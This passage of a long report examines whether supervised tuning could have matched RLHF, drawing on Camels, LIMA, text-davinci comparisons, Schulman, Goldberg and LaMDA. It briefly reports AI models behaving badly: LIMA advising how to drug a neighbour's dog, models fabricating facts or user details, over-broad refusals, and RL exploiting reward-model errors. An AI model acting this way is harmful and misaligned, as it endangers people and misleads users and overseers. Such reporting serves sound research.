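OpenAI's comparison left some doubt about whether its own customers and labellers had decided the result. In 2023, after Meta released LLaMA, a strong set of base models, an outside group could run a similar experiment in public. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA separately on 12 instruction datasets, all with ordinary supervised learning. The team came from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and several members had worked on Super-NaturalInstructions, so they had no obvious reason to want research datasets to fail.

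They measured open-ended quality with AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 compares a model's answer with one from text-davinci-003, OpenAI's PPO-trained model, and chooses the better. They also measured how often the models produced toxic text in response to prompts meant to elicit it. The table lists some of the datasets and the average length of their answers in tokens.

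| Tuning data for LLaMA 13B | Answer length | MMLU | Wins against text-davinci-003 | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.3 | – | 82.6% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 38.7 | 49.7 | 4.2% | 77.3% |
| New Flan collection | 31.2 | 50.6 | 3.2% | 61.4% |
| Dolly | 91.3 | 45.6 | 13.7% | 78.9% |
| Open Assistant | 212.5 | 43.3 | 58.1% | 5.2% |
| ShareGPT | 357.8 | 49.3 | 70.5% | 2.5% |

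Of the 12 datasets, the Flan data gave the best MMLU score and the worst win rate. The Open Assistant data, which people wrote from scratch as conversations with an assistant, barely changed the MMLU score, but GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to text-davinci-003 more often than not. This agrees with OpenAI's result, though the base model, requests and judge were different.

ShareGPT did best, but it is poor evidence of how chat models would do without RLHF. It consists of conversations that users shared from existing chatbots, so a model trained on it imitates chatbots that other companies trained. Open Assistant doesn't have this problem in the same form, but it appeared in April 2023, and its writers had probably seen ChatGPT and knew what a good assistant sounds like.

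People also wrote the answers in Dolly, but training on it hardly helped, so human authorship isn't enough. Dolly has only about 15,000 examples, and its answers are less than half as long as Open Assistant's. The number of examples can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had built a respectable baseline from about 13,000 prompts on a much larger model.

Answer length is the main reason to distrust the size of these differences. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in a model's answers. Wang and colleagues thought GPT-4 was biased towards long and varied responses, though they didn't believe it was merely counting words. A model trained on Flan data answers in a few words because its training examples do. Some of its losses may therefore be due to style, and a modest number of longer examples could have fixed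 them. Others must be more serious, because 31 tokens are too few for some requests, such as a short story.

Human raters judged a model tuned on human-written data somewhat more favorably than GPT-4 did. Wang and colleagues tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on a mixture of four human-written sources (Flan, worked reasoning problems, Dolly and Open Assistant). GPT-4 gave this model a win rate of 43.4 percent, below the 48.6 percent of a much smaller model whose training data also included output from OpenAI's models. But when 18 human raters judged whether each answer was acceptable on its own, the larger model gave acceptable answers more often, even if they were less appealing. Acceptable answers may be enough for many commercial uses, although a chatbot probably needs more than that to astonish the public.

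The same mixture shows how research data can outweigh conversational data. A 13-billion-parameter model tuned on Open Assistant alone had a win rate of 58.1 percent and a toxicity rate of 5.2 percent. When Open Assistant made up only about a seventh of the examples, as it did in the mixture, the win rate was 35.0 percent and the toxicity rate 76.9 percent. However, the model tuned on the mixture did much better at school mathematics, scoring 38.5 compared with 15.0. A company with both kinds of data would have had to work out the proportions, and choosing them by benchmark average would have led it away from what its users preferred.

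The toxicity figures matter for Habryka's argument because he thought supervised data would be a weak defence against offensive output. At 13 billion parameters, training on the supervised Open Assistant dataset cut the rate of toxic output from 82.6 to 5.2 percent, well below the 27.7 percent that Wang and colleagues measured for ChatGPT. This comparison makes the smaller models look better than they are. Wang and colleagues suspected that those trained on output from OpenAI's models had learned to refuse anything remotely sensitive, and something similar may explain Open Assistant's low rate. The effect was also much weaker at 7 billion parameters, where the Open Assistant model still produced toxic text 39.2 percent of the time. Research datasets helped less than Open Assistant at both sizes. At 13 billion parameters, worked reasoning problems brought the rate down to 43.9 percent and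 the new Flan collection to 61.4 percent.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same data, their largest mixture, which combined human-written data with output from OpenAI's models. The win rates were 23.5 percent for Pythia, 25.9 for OPT, 48.6 for LLaMA and 57.3 for LLaMA-2. Pretraining probably explains the difference, since OPT was trained on 180 billion tokens and LLaMA-2 on two trillion. This supports Christiano's claim that weak base models limited earlier chatbots. It also suggests that a supervised chatbot built on OPT in 2022 would have disappointed people even with the good conversational data of 2023.

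In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) went beyond the group's earlier supervised tuning. They improved the training mixture and then added direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They reported that the resulting family of models matched or exceeded a version of GPT-3.5 on several benchmarks. By then, a year after ChatGPT's release, researchers outside the large companies were training models on comparisons between answers as well as on instructions, and could do so without PPO.

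## How far supervised tuning on written answers goes without reinforcement learning

OpenAI sold instruction-following models for almost two years before it released one that its documentation describes as trained with PPO. The first was trained on demonstrations alone. The next two were trained with FeedME, which adds model samples that people rated 7 out of 7.

| Model | On sale from | Base model | Tuning |
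|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | January 2021 | GPT-3 | Demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | January 2022 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | PPO |

### How people came to credit RLHF

For most of 2022, people outside OpenAI generally believed that text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 were RLHF models. OpenAI's January 2022 announcement encouraged this belief. Its main text named RLHF as the core technique, described the reward model and PPO, and stated that "these InstructGPT models" were now the default for customers. Only a footnote mentioned that the models on sale used a slightly different method. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* later called reinforcement learning from human feedback "our main technique for aligning our deployed language models today".

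Readers could not easily have learned the difference from news coverage. Axios reported on launch day that people had annotated and rated the models' responses, which is true of both FeedME and PPO. OpenAI clarified this in autumn 2022 with an index of its models for researchers. Some forum users later accused the company of lying, while others thought its documentation was just very easy to misread.

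The index also revealed the name GPT-3.5. Until then, outsiders didn't know that text-davinci-002 had a new base model. They could easily credit RLHF for its large improvement over its predecessor, although OpenAI had not used PPO on either model.

### Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003

The last two models in the table come from the same base series, so comparing them should give some idea of what PPO added. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested both on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language-understanding task, and found them about equal on most tasks. In their view, RLHF makes responses more human-like but doesn't directly improve performance.

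One task was to decide whether a review was positive or negative about a particular feature, such as a laptop's battery. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three prompts. It includes code-davinci-002, the GPT-3.5 base model, which had no instruction tuning.

| Reviews and examples in the prompt | Base model | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops, none | 93.2 | 86.4 | 83.6 |
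| Laptops, one | 96.3 | 86.1 | 85.8 |
| Laptops, three | 97.0 | 85.5 | 86.0 |
| Restaurants, none | 94.3 | 91.5 | 89.4 |

The base model did best throughout, although Ye and colleagues tested it on only 100 reviews from each dataset. Tuning of either kind seems to have reduced accuracy somewhat on this task, and the differences between the tuned models are small. The paper's summary is also hard to follow on one task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. It lists this task both among those where text-davinci-003 was the best model without examples and among those where that model did worse than text-davinci-002.

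Scale AI, a company that supplies human labelling, got a different result for prompts without examples. Its *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, published within days of text-davinci-003's release, compared that model with text-davinci-002 at classifying 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 got 91.6 percent right and text-davinci-003 got 87.2 percent, a difference of 11 reviews that could be chance. Without examples, the newer model scored "more than 30% higher" and roughly matched the older model's score with examples. The older model must therefore have scored about 60 percent without examples if "30%" means percentage points, or about 70 percent if it means a ratio.

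The choice of prompts may explain why the two studies disagree. Ye and colleagues gathered many prompts and kept the three that worked best for each dataset. This helps a model that needs careful prompting, so it would hide another model's advantage on ordinary prompts. If so, PPO mainly made the model easier to use, which multitask tuning had also done for OPT.

The differences were clearer in writing. Scale AI found that text-davinci-003 could write a rhyming poem when asked, while text-davinci-002 mostly failed to rhyme. The newer model's summaries of Wikipedia introductions were about 65 percent longer, and when asked for a single sentence it used 42 words on average, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002. Scale AI had provided the human feedback for text-davinci-003, so it had an interest in a good result, but it also reported the wordiness and the lower score with examples.

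The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* compares an older and a newer model's answers to a user who wants to write a web application and asks which backend frameworks are available, with their pros and cons. The older model names three frameworks and adds that each has its own pros and cons. The newer one gives advantages and disadvantages for Node.js, Django and Ruby on Rails. Django and Ruby on Rails appear in both answers, so customers would mainly have noticed the newer model's added detail.

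When the new model came out, Jan Leike similarly said that it scored higher on human preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model.

### What else changed between the two models

PPO may not be the only cause of these differences. OpenAI said it generally trained each model on the best datasets available at the time, so text-davinci-003 may have learned from newer or better data. Some of its improvement could then have come from more supervised training.

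A more serious problem for this report's question is that the older model, text-davinci-002, may have partly learned to imitate the results of RLHF. When a forum user asked Leike which models had written the training samples rated seven, he said a mix of previously trained models, with very few samples from base models, if any. He didn't say how OpenAI had trained those earlier models, but some may have been the PPO models from the InstructGPT research. If so, the comparison understates how much RLHF contributed.

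FeedME can also do much of what reinforcement learning does. Suppose a model writes several responses to a prompt $x$, and training then fits the top-rated ones perfectly. The new probability of a response $y$ is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,P(7\mid x,y)$$

where $P(7\mid x,y)$ is the chance that a rater gives the response a seven. Maximising the RLHF objective, with its penalty for drifting from the supervised model, leads to a formula of the same shape:

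$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \propto \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Supervised tuning on a model's highest-rated answers and reinforcement learning both start from what the model already writes and shift probability towards what people like. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers are good, and raters give the top score to 30 percent of the good answers and 2 percent of the others. After one round of imitating the top-scoring answers, 79 percent of the model's answers are good. After a second round with fresh samples and ratings, the share rises to 98 percent.

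Real training would not go so smoothly, and the ratings are expensive. In this example only 7.6 percent of the first samples get a seven, so raters would have to read about 130,000 answers to collect 10,000 for training, then start again for the next round. A reward model can score any number of new samples once people have labelled enough comparisons. Designers using RLHF can also favour good answers as strongly as they want by lowering $\beta$, although a lower penalty makes it easier for the model to exploit errors in the reward model.

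### Schulman's estimate

In a 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, whether anybody could have made it with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman said that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have made something "decently close", but he didn't think one round of fine-tuning on purely human-written data would have been enough.

Schulman thought that without reinforcement learning, one would want several rounds of people editing the model's own outputs and training the model on the edited versions. He reasoned that a model has trouble fitting human answers exactly, even very good ones, because it may not be able to write them, while an edited version of its own answer is closer to what it can produce. He said this procedure "looks a bit more like RL" and could have come pretty close to ChatGPT, but would have been non-trivial.

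Schulman's substitute needs no reward model or PPO, which supports Christiano on the technique. It gives less support to a simple version of Christiano's proposal, in which a company collects good conversations and fine-tunes on them once, because the company would need a staff of editors and would have to repeat the process. Schulman was also estimating what would have happened, not reporting an experiment, though few people were in a better position to judge.

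He said text-davinci-003 with a chat interface would also have been decently close to ChatGPT, though it was worse at getting facts right and knowing its own limitations. He thought the chat format had helped because labellers had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave. The earlier task of completing a text helpfully had confused both them and the model. Some of ChatGPT's advantage therefore came from giving labellers a clearer task, which would also have improved demonstrations.

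### LIMA and its thousand examples

Half a year after ChatGPT's release, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested in *LIMA* how little supervised data a good assistant needs. They tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples with the ordinary supervised loss, without a reward model or ratings of model outputs.

Three quarters of the examples came from public websites: 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit community for writing stories from a given premise. The team wrote another 200 themselves and took 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. From Stack Exchange they chose top answers with a score of at least ten, and dropped any shorter than 1,200 characters or written in the first person. They picked the Reddit stories by hand because popular posts there tend to be jokes. The selection used readers' votes on answers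 written by people, so it didn't require an existing chatbot.

Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts.

| System | LIMA's answer was as good or better |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 65% |
| Google's Bard | 58% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

These figures, including the 65 percent against text-davinci-003, count ties as well as LIMA's wins. Raters strictly preferred text-davinci-003, which was trained with PPO, in only 35 percent of cases, and LIMA did at least respectably against much more polished products.

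The result doesn't measure what reinforcement learning would have added to LIMA, because the rival systems had different base models and Zhou and colleagues did not train an RLHF version of LLaMA for comparison. They also wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. Separate groups wrote the training and test prompts, but the groups had been in close contact, and the team acknowledged that this left similarities in the data. LIMA's long answers may also have helped, since raters often like length. It learned to write them from Stack Exchange answers that averaged over 500 tokens and wikiHow articles that averaged over 1,800.

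One comparison did use the same base model, LLaMA 65B. Raters tended to prefer LIMA to a version the team tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, although LIMA had learned from a fiftieth as many. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, using up to 16 times as much Stack Exchange data made no difference to ChatGPT's grades for answer quality. Filtering the data for good answers raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Varied questions also worked better than wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something.

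LIMA is encouraging for a company without RLHF because it suggests that a small team could prepare enough data in a few weeks or months. Most of its sources were already online in 2021. However, LIMA's team worked in 2023 and deliberately imitated the style of an AI assistant, which gave them an advantage over anyone who had to invent that style. They also had a strong base model. By Schulman's account, OpenAI had one when GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022.

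LIMA could hold a conversation, though none of its training examples had more than one turn. In ten test conversations, it failed on 15 of 42 turns. The team then added 30 dialogues, 20 of them adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and retrained the model, which then failed on one of 46 turns. The share of excellent responses rose from 45 to 76 percent. Ten conversations are a small test, but a company could easily collect 30 dialogues.

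LIMA was not always reliable. When Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of its answers individually, half were excellent and six failed to do what the prompt asked. They noted that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often lead to a weak response, and that writing good examples takes careful work that is hard to scale up.

LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. In one of these, a user plans to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog and asks what would look natural. LIMA recommended an antihistamine and began to explain how to give it. Only 13 of its training examples dealt with requests of this kind, so a company could probably have made the model safer by writing more. But a public chatbot with a failure rate close to this would soon embarrass its maker, which was Habryka's concern.

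### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explained LIMA's success with the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later tuning teaches it which formats to use with people. If this is true, a fairly small set of examples should be enough for tuning.

OpenAI had suggested something similar about RLHF in January 2022, writing that one could think of the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. If so, RLHF doesn't teach a model much either, which makes it more plausible that another method could do the same job.

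The hypothesis is mainly about what a model can do, but a company also cares how often the model does it. A model may be able to refuse dangerous requests and still answer one in five of them. LIMA's results fit the claim about ability quite well, but its failures suggest that a thousand examples don't make good behaviour dependable.

Later experience at OpenAI also counts against the idea that a little tuning is enough. Patel observed in 2024 that the then-current GPT-4 had an Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons, about 100 points above the original version's. A lead that size corresponds to winning about 64 percent of comparisons. Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training, meaning everything done after pretraining, and listed better data, more data, different kinds of annotation, and repeated rounds of release and collection. People may partly have been rewarding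 style, so the gain doesn't refute the claim about knowledge, but OpenAI evidently kept finding improvements long after the first thousand examples.

### Human-written data, copied answers and prompts

Dolly, from the software company Databricks, and Open Assistant, a volunteer project, were larger attempts to tune chatbots on answers that people had written. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a model tuned on Open Assistant's data handled open-ended requests far better than one tuned on Dolly's. LIMA's experiments may explain the difference. In them, the quality and variety of the examples mattered more than their number, and a consistent style helped.

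Alpaca and Vicuna, which people sometimes cite as proof that RLHF is unnecessary, used only supervised tuning, but they were tuned on answers from OpenAI's models. Nobody could have built them before those models existed. Vicuna learned from conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, and its makers advertised it as having 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4.

URIAL, a method Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues published in December 2023, uses no tuning and instead puts a short preamble and three fixed examples of good answers before each request. They reported that strong base models prompted this way could match some versions of the same models tuned with supervised learning or RLHF. This favours the superficial alignment hypothesis, since three examples in a prompt can hardly teach a model much.

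Prompting did less for the original GPT-3, which lost clearly to InstructGPT even with a well-chosen prefix. Ye and colleagues found that GPT-3 could handle many classification tasks without examples if the prompt ended with the word "Answer". Without that word, it usually failed to give a usable answer on most of the datasets they tried, so a user who left it out might not have discovered the ability. Strong base models of 2023 may have been easier to prompt because they were better models, and those trained on recent web text may also have seen chatbot transcripts.

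### Why reinforcement learning might still add something

The most practical reason to go beyond written answers is that people can judge answers better than they can write them. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives the example of a backflip, where people can easily say which of two is better but would struggle to define a good one as an exact formula. Most couldn't demonstrate one either. Similarly, a labeller may recognise an excellent explanation of tax law without being able to write it. If a model occasionally produces such explanations, training on comparisons can make them more common, while training on written answers limits the model to roughly what the labellers write.

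Demonstrations may not be essential. In an interview published by the software company Arize, Long Ouyang, InstructGPT's lead author, said his team sometimes skipped them. A model prompted with a few examples could already write acceptable answers for people to compare. This suggests that a lab with a strong base model could start with comparisons, and that OpenAI's researchers found these more useful than extra demonstrations in at least some cases.

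In a short note, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) considered several explanations for why RLHF might beat imitation. One was that supervised training penalises a model for any departure from the demonstrator's wording, even if its own wording is equally good. He found this intuitive but not very convincing, because supervised training works well in practice.

He took the argument about negative feedback more seriously. A model that only sees correct answers depends on the demonstrator to choose them well. If every demonstration about health ends with advice to see a doctor, the model might learn to add this advice to health questions or to all questions, and the demonstrations may not show which is right. If the model writes its own answers and adds the advice to one about cooking, a rater can mark it down. Learning theory supports the general point that a learner is much harder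 to mislead when it can test its guesses.

Goldberg's main argument, which he took from a talk by Schulman, is that demonstrations can teach a model to make up answers when it has to rely on its own knowledge. Suppose a demonstration gives the correct birthplace of an obscure poet. If the model already knows the birthplace, training teaches it to use what it knows. If it doesn't, training still teaches it to give that answer. It may just memorise the fact, which does little harm, but any general lesson it learns will be to state a birthplace whether or not it knows one. The people writing demonstrations can't easily prevent this because they don't know what the model knows.

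With reinforcement learning, the model gives its own answer and gets a low score if the answer is wrong. The scores have to be chosen with some care. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −3. A model that is right with probability $p$ does better to answer only if

$$p - 3(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{so } p > 0.75$$

If a wrong answer earned 0 as well, the model would never lose by guessing. Goldberg proposed roughly this kind of scoring but warned that it is hard to get right. He also noted that the model may never say "I don't know" unless supervised training first teaches it to, and that it could learn to say it too often.

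The argument supports PPO less than it may seem to, because Goldberg counted any method with an external scoring function as reinforcement learning, which would include FeedME. When a model imitates its own top-rated answers, those answers will mostly contain facts it knows, since guesses are usually wrong and a careful rater won't give a wrong answer the top rating. A laboratory could also ask the model each question several times, check the answers, and write "I don't know" as the demonstration for questions it keeps getting wrong. Both methods need people, or some other check, to evaluate the model's answers, but neither needs PPO.

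PPO alone didn't stop models from making things up either. OpenAI trained both text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT with reinforcement learning, but Leike acknowledged that text-davinci-003 still sometimes made things up, and Schulman thought ChatGPT was better at recognising its limits. The answers labellers rewarded probably mattered as much as the algorithm.

Goldberg's argument applies particularly to models like Alpaca. A base model trained to copy GPT's answers may have learned different facts from GPT, so the training could teach it to assert things it hasn't learned and to decline questions it could have answered. It may sound much like GPT while being less accurate, and human raters could easily miss this in a short test.

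### When imitation matches preference training

If the demonstrations are good enough, preference training may add little. Sharma, Keh and colleagues tested this in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), using AI models in place of human writers and raters. On a set of user prompts, they had a strong model such as GPT-4 either write answers for another model to imitate or choose the better of two answers, and compared the results. For the preference training they used direct preference optimisation, with some additional tests of PPO.

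Many open-source projects had first trained models on GPT-3.5's answers and then on GPT-4's preferences. Sharma and colleagues confirmed that the second step helped, adding more than ten percentage points to the win rate against text-davinci-003 for most base models. But training on GPT-4's answers alone worked as well or better for every base model they tried. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, preference training added little or nothing. The apparent benefit had come mostly from using a stronger model for the preferences than for the answers.

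The models trained on GPT-4's preferences gained no clear advantage, even though GPT-4 also judged the final answers, which favoured them. Sharma and colleagues suggested that a student model may be too weak to produce good answers for the critic to choose. In a simplified simulation with 100 possible actions, the student's typical action ranked around the 40th percentile and the teacher's around the 80th. Training on preferences between its own actions improved the student, but copying the teacher improved it more, because the student seldom tried the teacher's good actions by itself.

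They warned against applying the result to human feedback, which had produced clear gains in other studies. People asked to write thousands of answers may not put much effort into each, and may not know enough to write a good one, but they can still prefer a long, detailed answer when they see it. People are then worse at writing answers than at rating them, just as GPT-3.5 is a worse teacher than GPT-4 is a critic. OpenAI was in this position in 2021 and 2022, when it had contractors but no stronger chatbot to imitate.

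A laboratory without RLHF could have narrowed this gap by paying experts, editing model outputs or selecting good answers from the web, as LIMA did. Each would have taken time or money, and the LIMA results suggest that the model would still have failed more often than a company might like. Schulman's "decently close" seems a reasonable estimate of the model's quality if the laboratory had a base model as good as GPT-3.5 and was willing to do several rounds of tuning.

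Preference training has remained a standard step. The 2026 slides on RLHF list it after instruction tuning and before a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify. Developers evidently still find it useful, even though they can now generate answers for supervised tuning with models far stronger than any available in 2022.

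## Chatbots built without reinforcement learning

Christiano's boldest claim was that a chatbot trained by supervised learning on good dialogues would have had nearly the same effect as ChatGPT. Nobody has published that experiment with ChatGPT's base model, but several companies built chatbots in 2022 and early 2023 that may not have used reinforcement learning. Google documented one of them, LaMDA, in detail. Much less is public about the others, and people still disagree about whether Microsoft's Sydney, which came up most in the dispute, was built without reinforcement learning.

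### How Google built LaMDA

In January 2022, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas et al., 2022) described a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters. Google first trained the models to predict the next token in 1.56 trillion words of web text and public dialogue, including 1.12 billion conversations. Earlier chatbots, such as Google's Meena, had learned from dialogue alone. Because LaMDA's training data also included other web text, its base model could serve as a general language model, and the FLAN team used it as one.

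Google then paid crowdworkers to hold 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, each 14 to 30 turns long, on any topic. Other crowdworkers judged whether each of its replies was sensible, specific and interesting. A sensible reply fits the conversation and doesn't contradict anything in it. A specific one wouldn't fit many other conversations, so "Me too" isn't a specific reply to "I love Eurovision." An interesting one might catch someone's attention or be witty or unexpected. Five people rated each reply, and it counted as sensible, specific or interesting if at least three of them said it was. Sensibleness alone would have been a poor target, since a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70 percent on it.

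For safety, Google collected another 8,000 conversations. In some, crowdworkers chatted naturally or raised sensitive topics, and in others they tried to provoke harmful replies. Raters checked the replies against a list of objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, based on Google's published AI principles.

Google trained the language model to predict these ratings. Each training example contained a conversation, a reply, the name of a quality and the rating, and Google computed the loss only on the rating. For example, the model might learn to put a 1 after "sensible" and a 0 after "interesting" when the reply to "What's up?" is "not much". Since the same model writes the replies and rates them, rating a reply takes only a few extra tokens.

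When a user writes something, LaMDA generates several candidate replies and drops any whose predicted safety is below a threshold. It ranks the rest by

$$\text{score} = 3P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

where each $P$ is the predicted chance that raters would say yes. Suppose a user mentions that they are thinking of taking up the cello at 40, and the safety threshold is 0.8. The candidates and probabilities below are invented.

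| Candidate reply | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's nice." | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| "You could rent one for a few months before you buy." | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 4.00 |
| "Why bother? Your fingers are too old for it." | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 4.25 |

The insult has the highest score, but the safety filter has already removed it, so the user gets the advice about renting. The triple weight on sensibleness protects against amusing nonsense, because a reply that is 0.3 less likely to be sensible loses 0.9 points, nearly the most it could gain by being more interesting.

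Google also used the classifiers, which were trained on the crowdworkers' ratings, to choose training text. It scored 2.5 million turns of public dialogue from the pretraining data, kept the 800,000 classified as safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and used the ordinary supervised loss to tune LaMDA to produce those replies.

The last step dealt with factual errors. Google gave LaMDA a search system, a calculator and a translator. Crowdworkers looked up the factual claims in 40,000 turns of dialogue and rewrote replies to match what they found. LaMDA learned to imitate the searches and the rewriting.

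In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA's first draft included the claim that she had inspired the artist Miró. This is unlikely, because Miró was active from 1918 and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. LaMDA searched for the two names together, and when the results did not support the claim, it substituted a remark about her practice of Japanese flower arrangement and added a link. The user would normally see only the final version.

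This part of LaMDA's training resembles the rounds of edited outputs that Schulman suggested as a substitute for reinforcement learning. Google used this method only for factual claims, but had the staff and procedure in place well before ChatGPT.

### How people rated the base and tuned models

Thoppilan and colleagues tested LaMDA and its base model in two roles, as Mount Everest teaching facts about itself and as a music recommender. They set up each role with a few opening messages, the same for both models. Crowdworkers then talked with the models for 600 turns in all, and a separate group rated the replies.

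| Role | Helpful, base | Helpful, LaMDA | In character, base | LaMDA in character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Everest | 18% | 65% | 85% | 91% |
| Music recommender | 31% | 57% | 84% | 89% |

The base model could already play a role, but it was seldom useful. When a user asked it, as Mount Everest, how tall it was, it replied that the user was probably "not worthy" of the information, while LaMDA gave the height. But about 30 percent of LaMDA's replies as Everest contained facts that raters couldn't trace to a known source, and about 7 percent of its replies as a music recommender contained a broken link.

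On the general tests, 92.3 percent of the largest LaMDA's replies were sensible. Known sources supported 73.2 percent of its replies that made factual claims. Tuning improved every measure at all three model sizes. Without tuning, larger base models gave better and more factual replies but hardly any safer ones, which makes sense because a larger model also predicts offensive text better.

Google also had crowdworkers write their own replies to the test conversations. LaMDA's replies came close to theirs on several measures of quality and were more interesting, but the crowdworkers' replies were much safer. Crowdworkers who could use the search tools also supported their claims much better than LaMDA did. When they didn't have the tools, LaMDA's replies were more informative than theirs. Thoppilan and colleagues warned that the crowdworkers may be a weak baseline, because they had little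 training and no extra pay for witty replies.

The quality tests used conversations of at most three turns, so they don't show how well LaMDA handles longer ones. According to Thoppilan and colleagues, LaMDA could repeatedly promise to answer a question later, try to end the conversation early or make up details about the user. They also thought rare inappropriate replies would need more work. Still, the result they found most noteworthy was how much a dialogue model could improve with human data amounting to less than 0.001 percent of the data used in pretraining.

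### Ratings without reinforcement learning

LaMDA falls between plain supervised tuning and RLHF. Its classifiers score replies much as a reward model does, but LaMDA mostly uses those scores to choose among replies it has already generated, while RLHF uses the reward model's scores to train the chat model itself.

A safety filter gives developers part of the control over bad output that Habryka valued in RLHF. It can block insults they never thought of, provided its classifier identifies them as insults.

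But selection can't help if all the candidates are bad. When Google tested the base model, it drew 16 candidates for each reply. If 10 percent of a model's replies are good, there is an 81 percent chance that at least one of 16 will be good. If only 1 percent are good, the chance is 15 percent. The company also has to pay for the extra candidates every time somebody uses the chatbot, while most of the cost of reinforcement learning comes during training.

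Google could have built LaMDA as it did even if nobody had invented RLHF in the narrow sense, but not without human ratings. LaMDA is therefore no better than text-davinci-002 as evidence that written answers alone are enough to train a chatbot.

LaMDA is more useful for the other counterfactual, in which the safety researchers who developed RLHF are missing. None of the instruction-tuning teams had paid people to interact with a model and judge what it wrote. Google's dialogue team did this on a fairly large scale, and gave safety its own set of labels. So OpenAI's alignment team was not the only group willing to pay for human judgements of a language model, though Google's team did know of the idea of alignment, and Thoppilan and colleagues described their safety work as a kind of "AI value alignment". But the raters' quality labels didn't cover whether a reply did what the user had asked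 for. A rater could find a reply sensible, specific and interesting even if it didn't help the user write a cover letter.

### Who combined instructions with conversation

In 2021, Google had two models tuned from the same base, FLAN to follow instructions and LaMDA to hold conversations. Some people worked on both, including Maarten Bosma, who conceived FLAN and co-authored the LaMDA paper. Combining the two would have been technically simple, since a laboratory can train on a mix of instruction and dialogue data with the same loss.

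The result would probably have been more useful than either FLAN or LaMDA. FLAN learned from its data to give short answers to research questions, and Google presented LaMDA mainly as a companion for open-ended talk. Schulman told Patel that the examples in Google's papers looked like "fun applications" in which the model took on a persona. LaMDA playing Mount Everest fits that description. He contrasted these applications with something functional that could help him rewrite his code.

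Before ChatGPT, Google took a small step towards combining instruction tuning with dialogue training by adding some dialogue to the 2022 Flan training data, but it still judged the resulting models mainly on benchmarks. Meta's OPT-IML team also tried adding dialogue, then left it out because benchmark scores fell. The best-documented full combination of the two is OpenAI's, which used reinforcement learning.

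Schulman's account suggests that a chat assistant wasn't an obvious priority even at OpenAI. He had worked on WebGPT, which answered questions using a web browser. He thought the next version should be conversational because people usually want to ask follow-up questions, and his team began building a chat assistant on GPT-3.5 in early 2022. OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort was still the instruction-following models it was selling. When GPT-4 finished training that August, its first instruction-tuned versions were so impressive that people at OpenAI "forgot about chat for a little while". The team didn't mix the instruction data with the chat data until later.

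OpenAI therefore took most of a year to combine the two, even though both projects were in the same building. Google could have been just as slow. It may also have tried the combination privately, but no public account establishes that it did.

ChatGPT's makers thought the conversational data had made a large difference. For MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, interviewed four of them. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, said that the team had started from the same language model as InstructGPT and used a similar method, with "some conversational data" and a few changes to the training process. The team hadn't expected much from this, but the data turned out to have "a big positive impact". (He presumably had in mind the later instruction-following models built on GPT-3.5, since the original InstructGPT models came from GPT-3.)

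Schulman said in the same article that ChatGPT scored about the same as the earlier models on standard benchmarks, but that it more readily inferred what users wanted and let them reach it through back-and-forth conversation. Jan Leike said the same basic models had been on OpenAI's API for almost a year.

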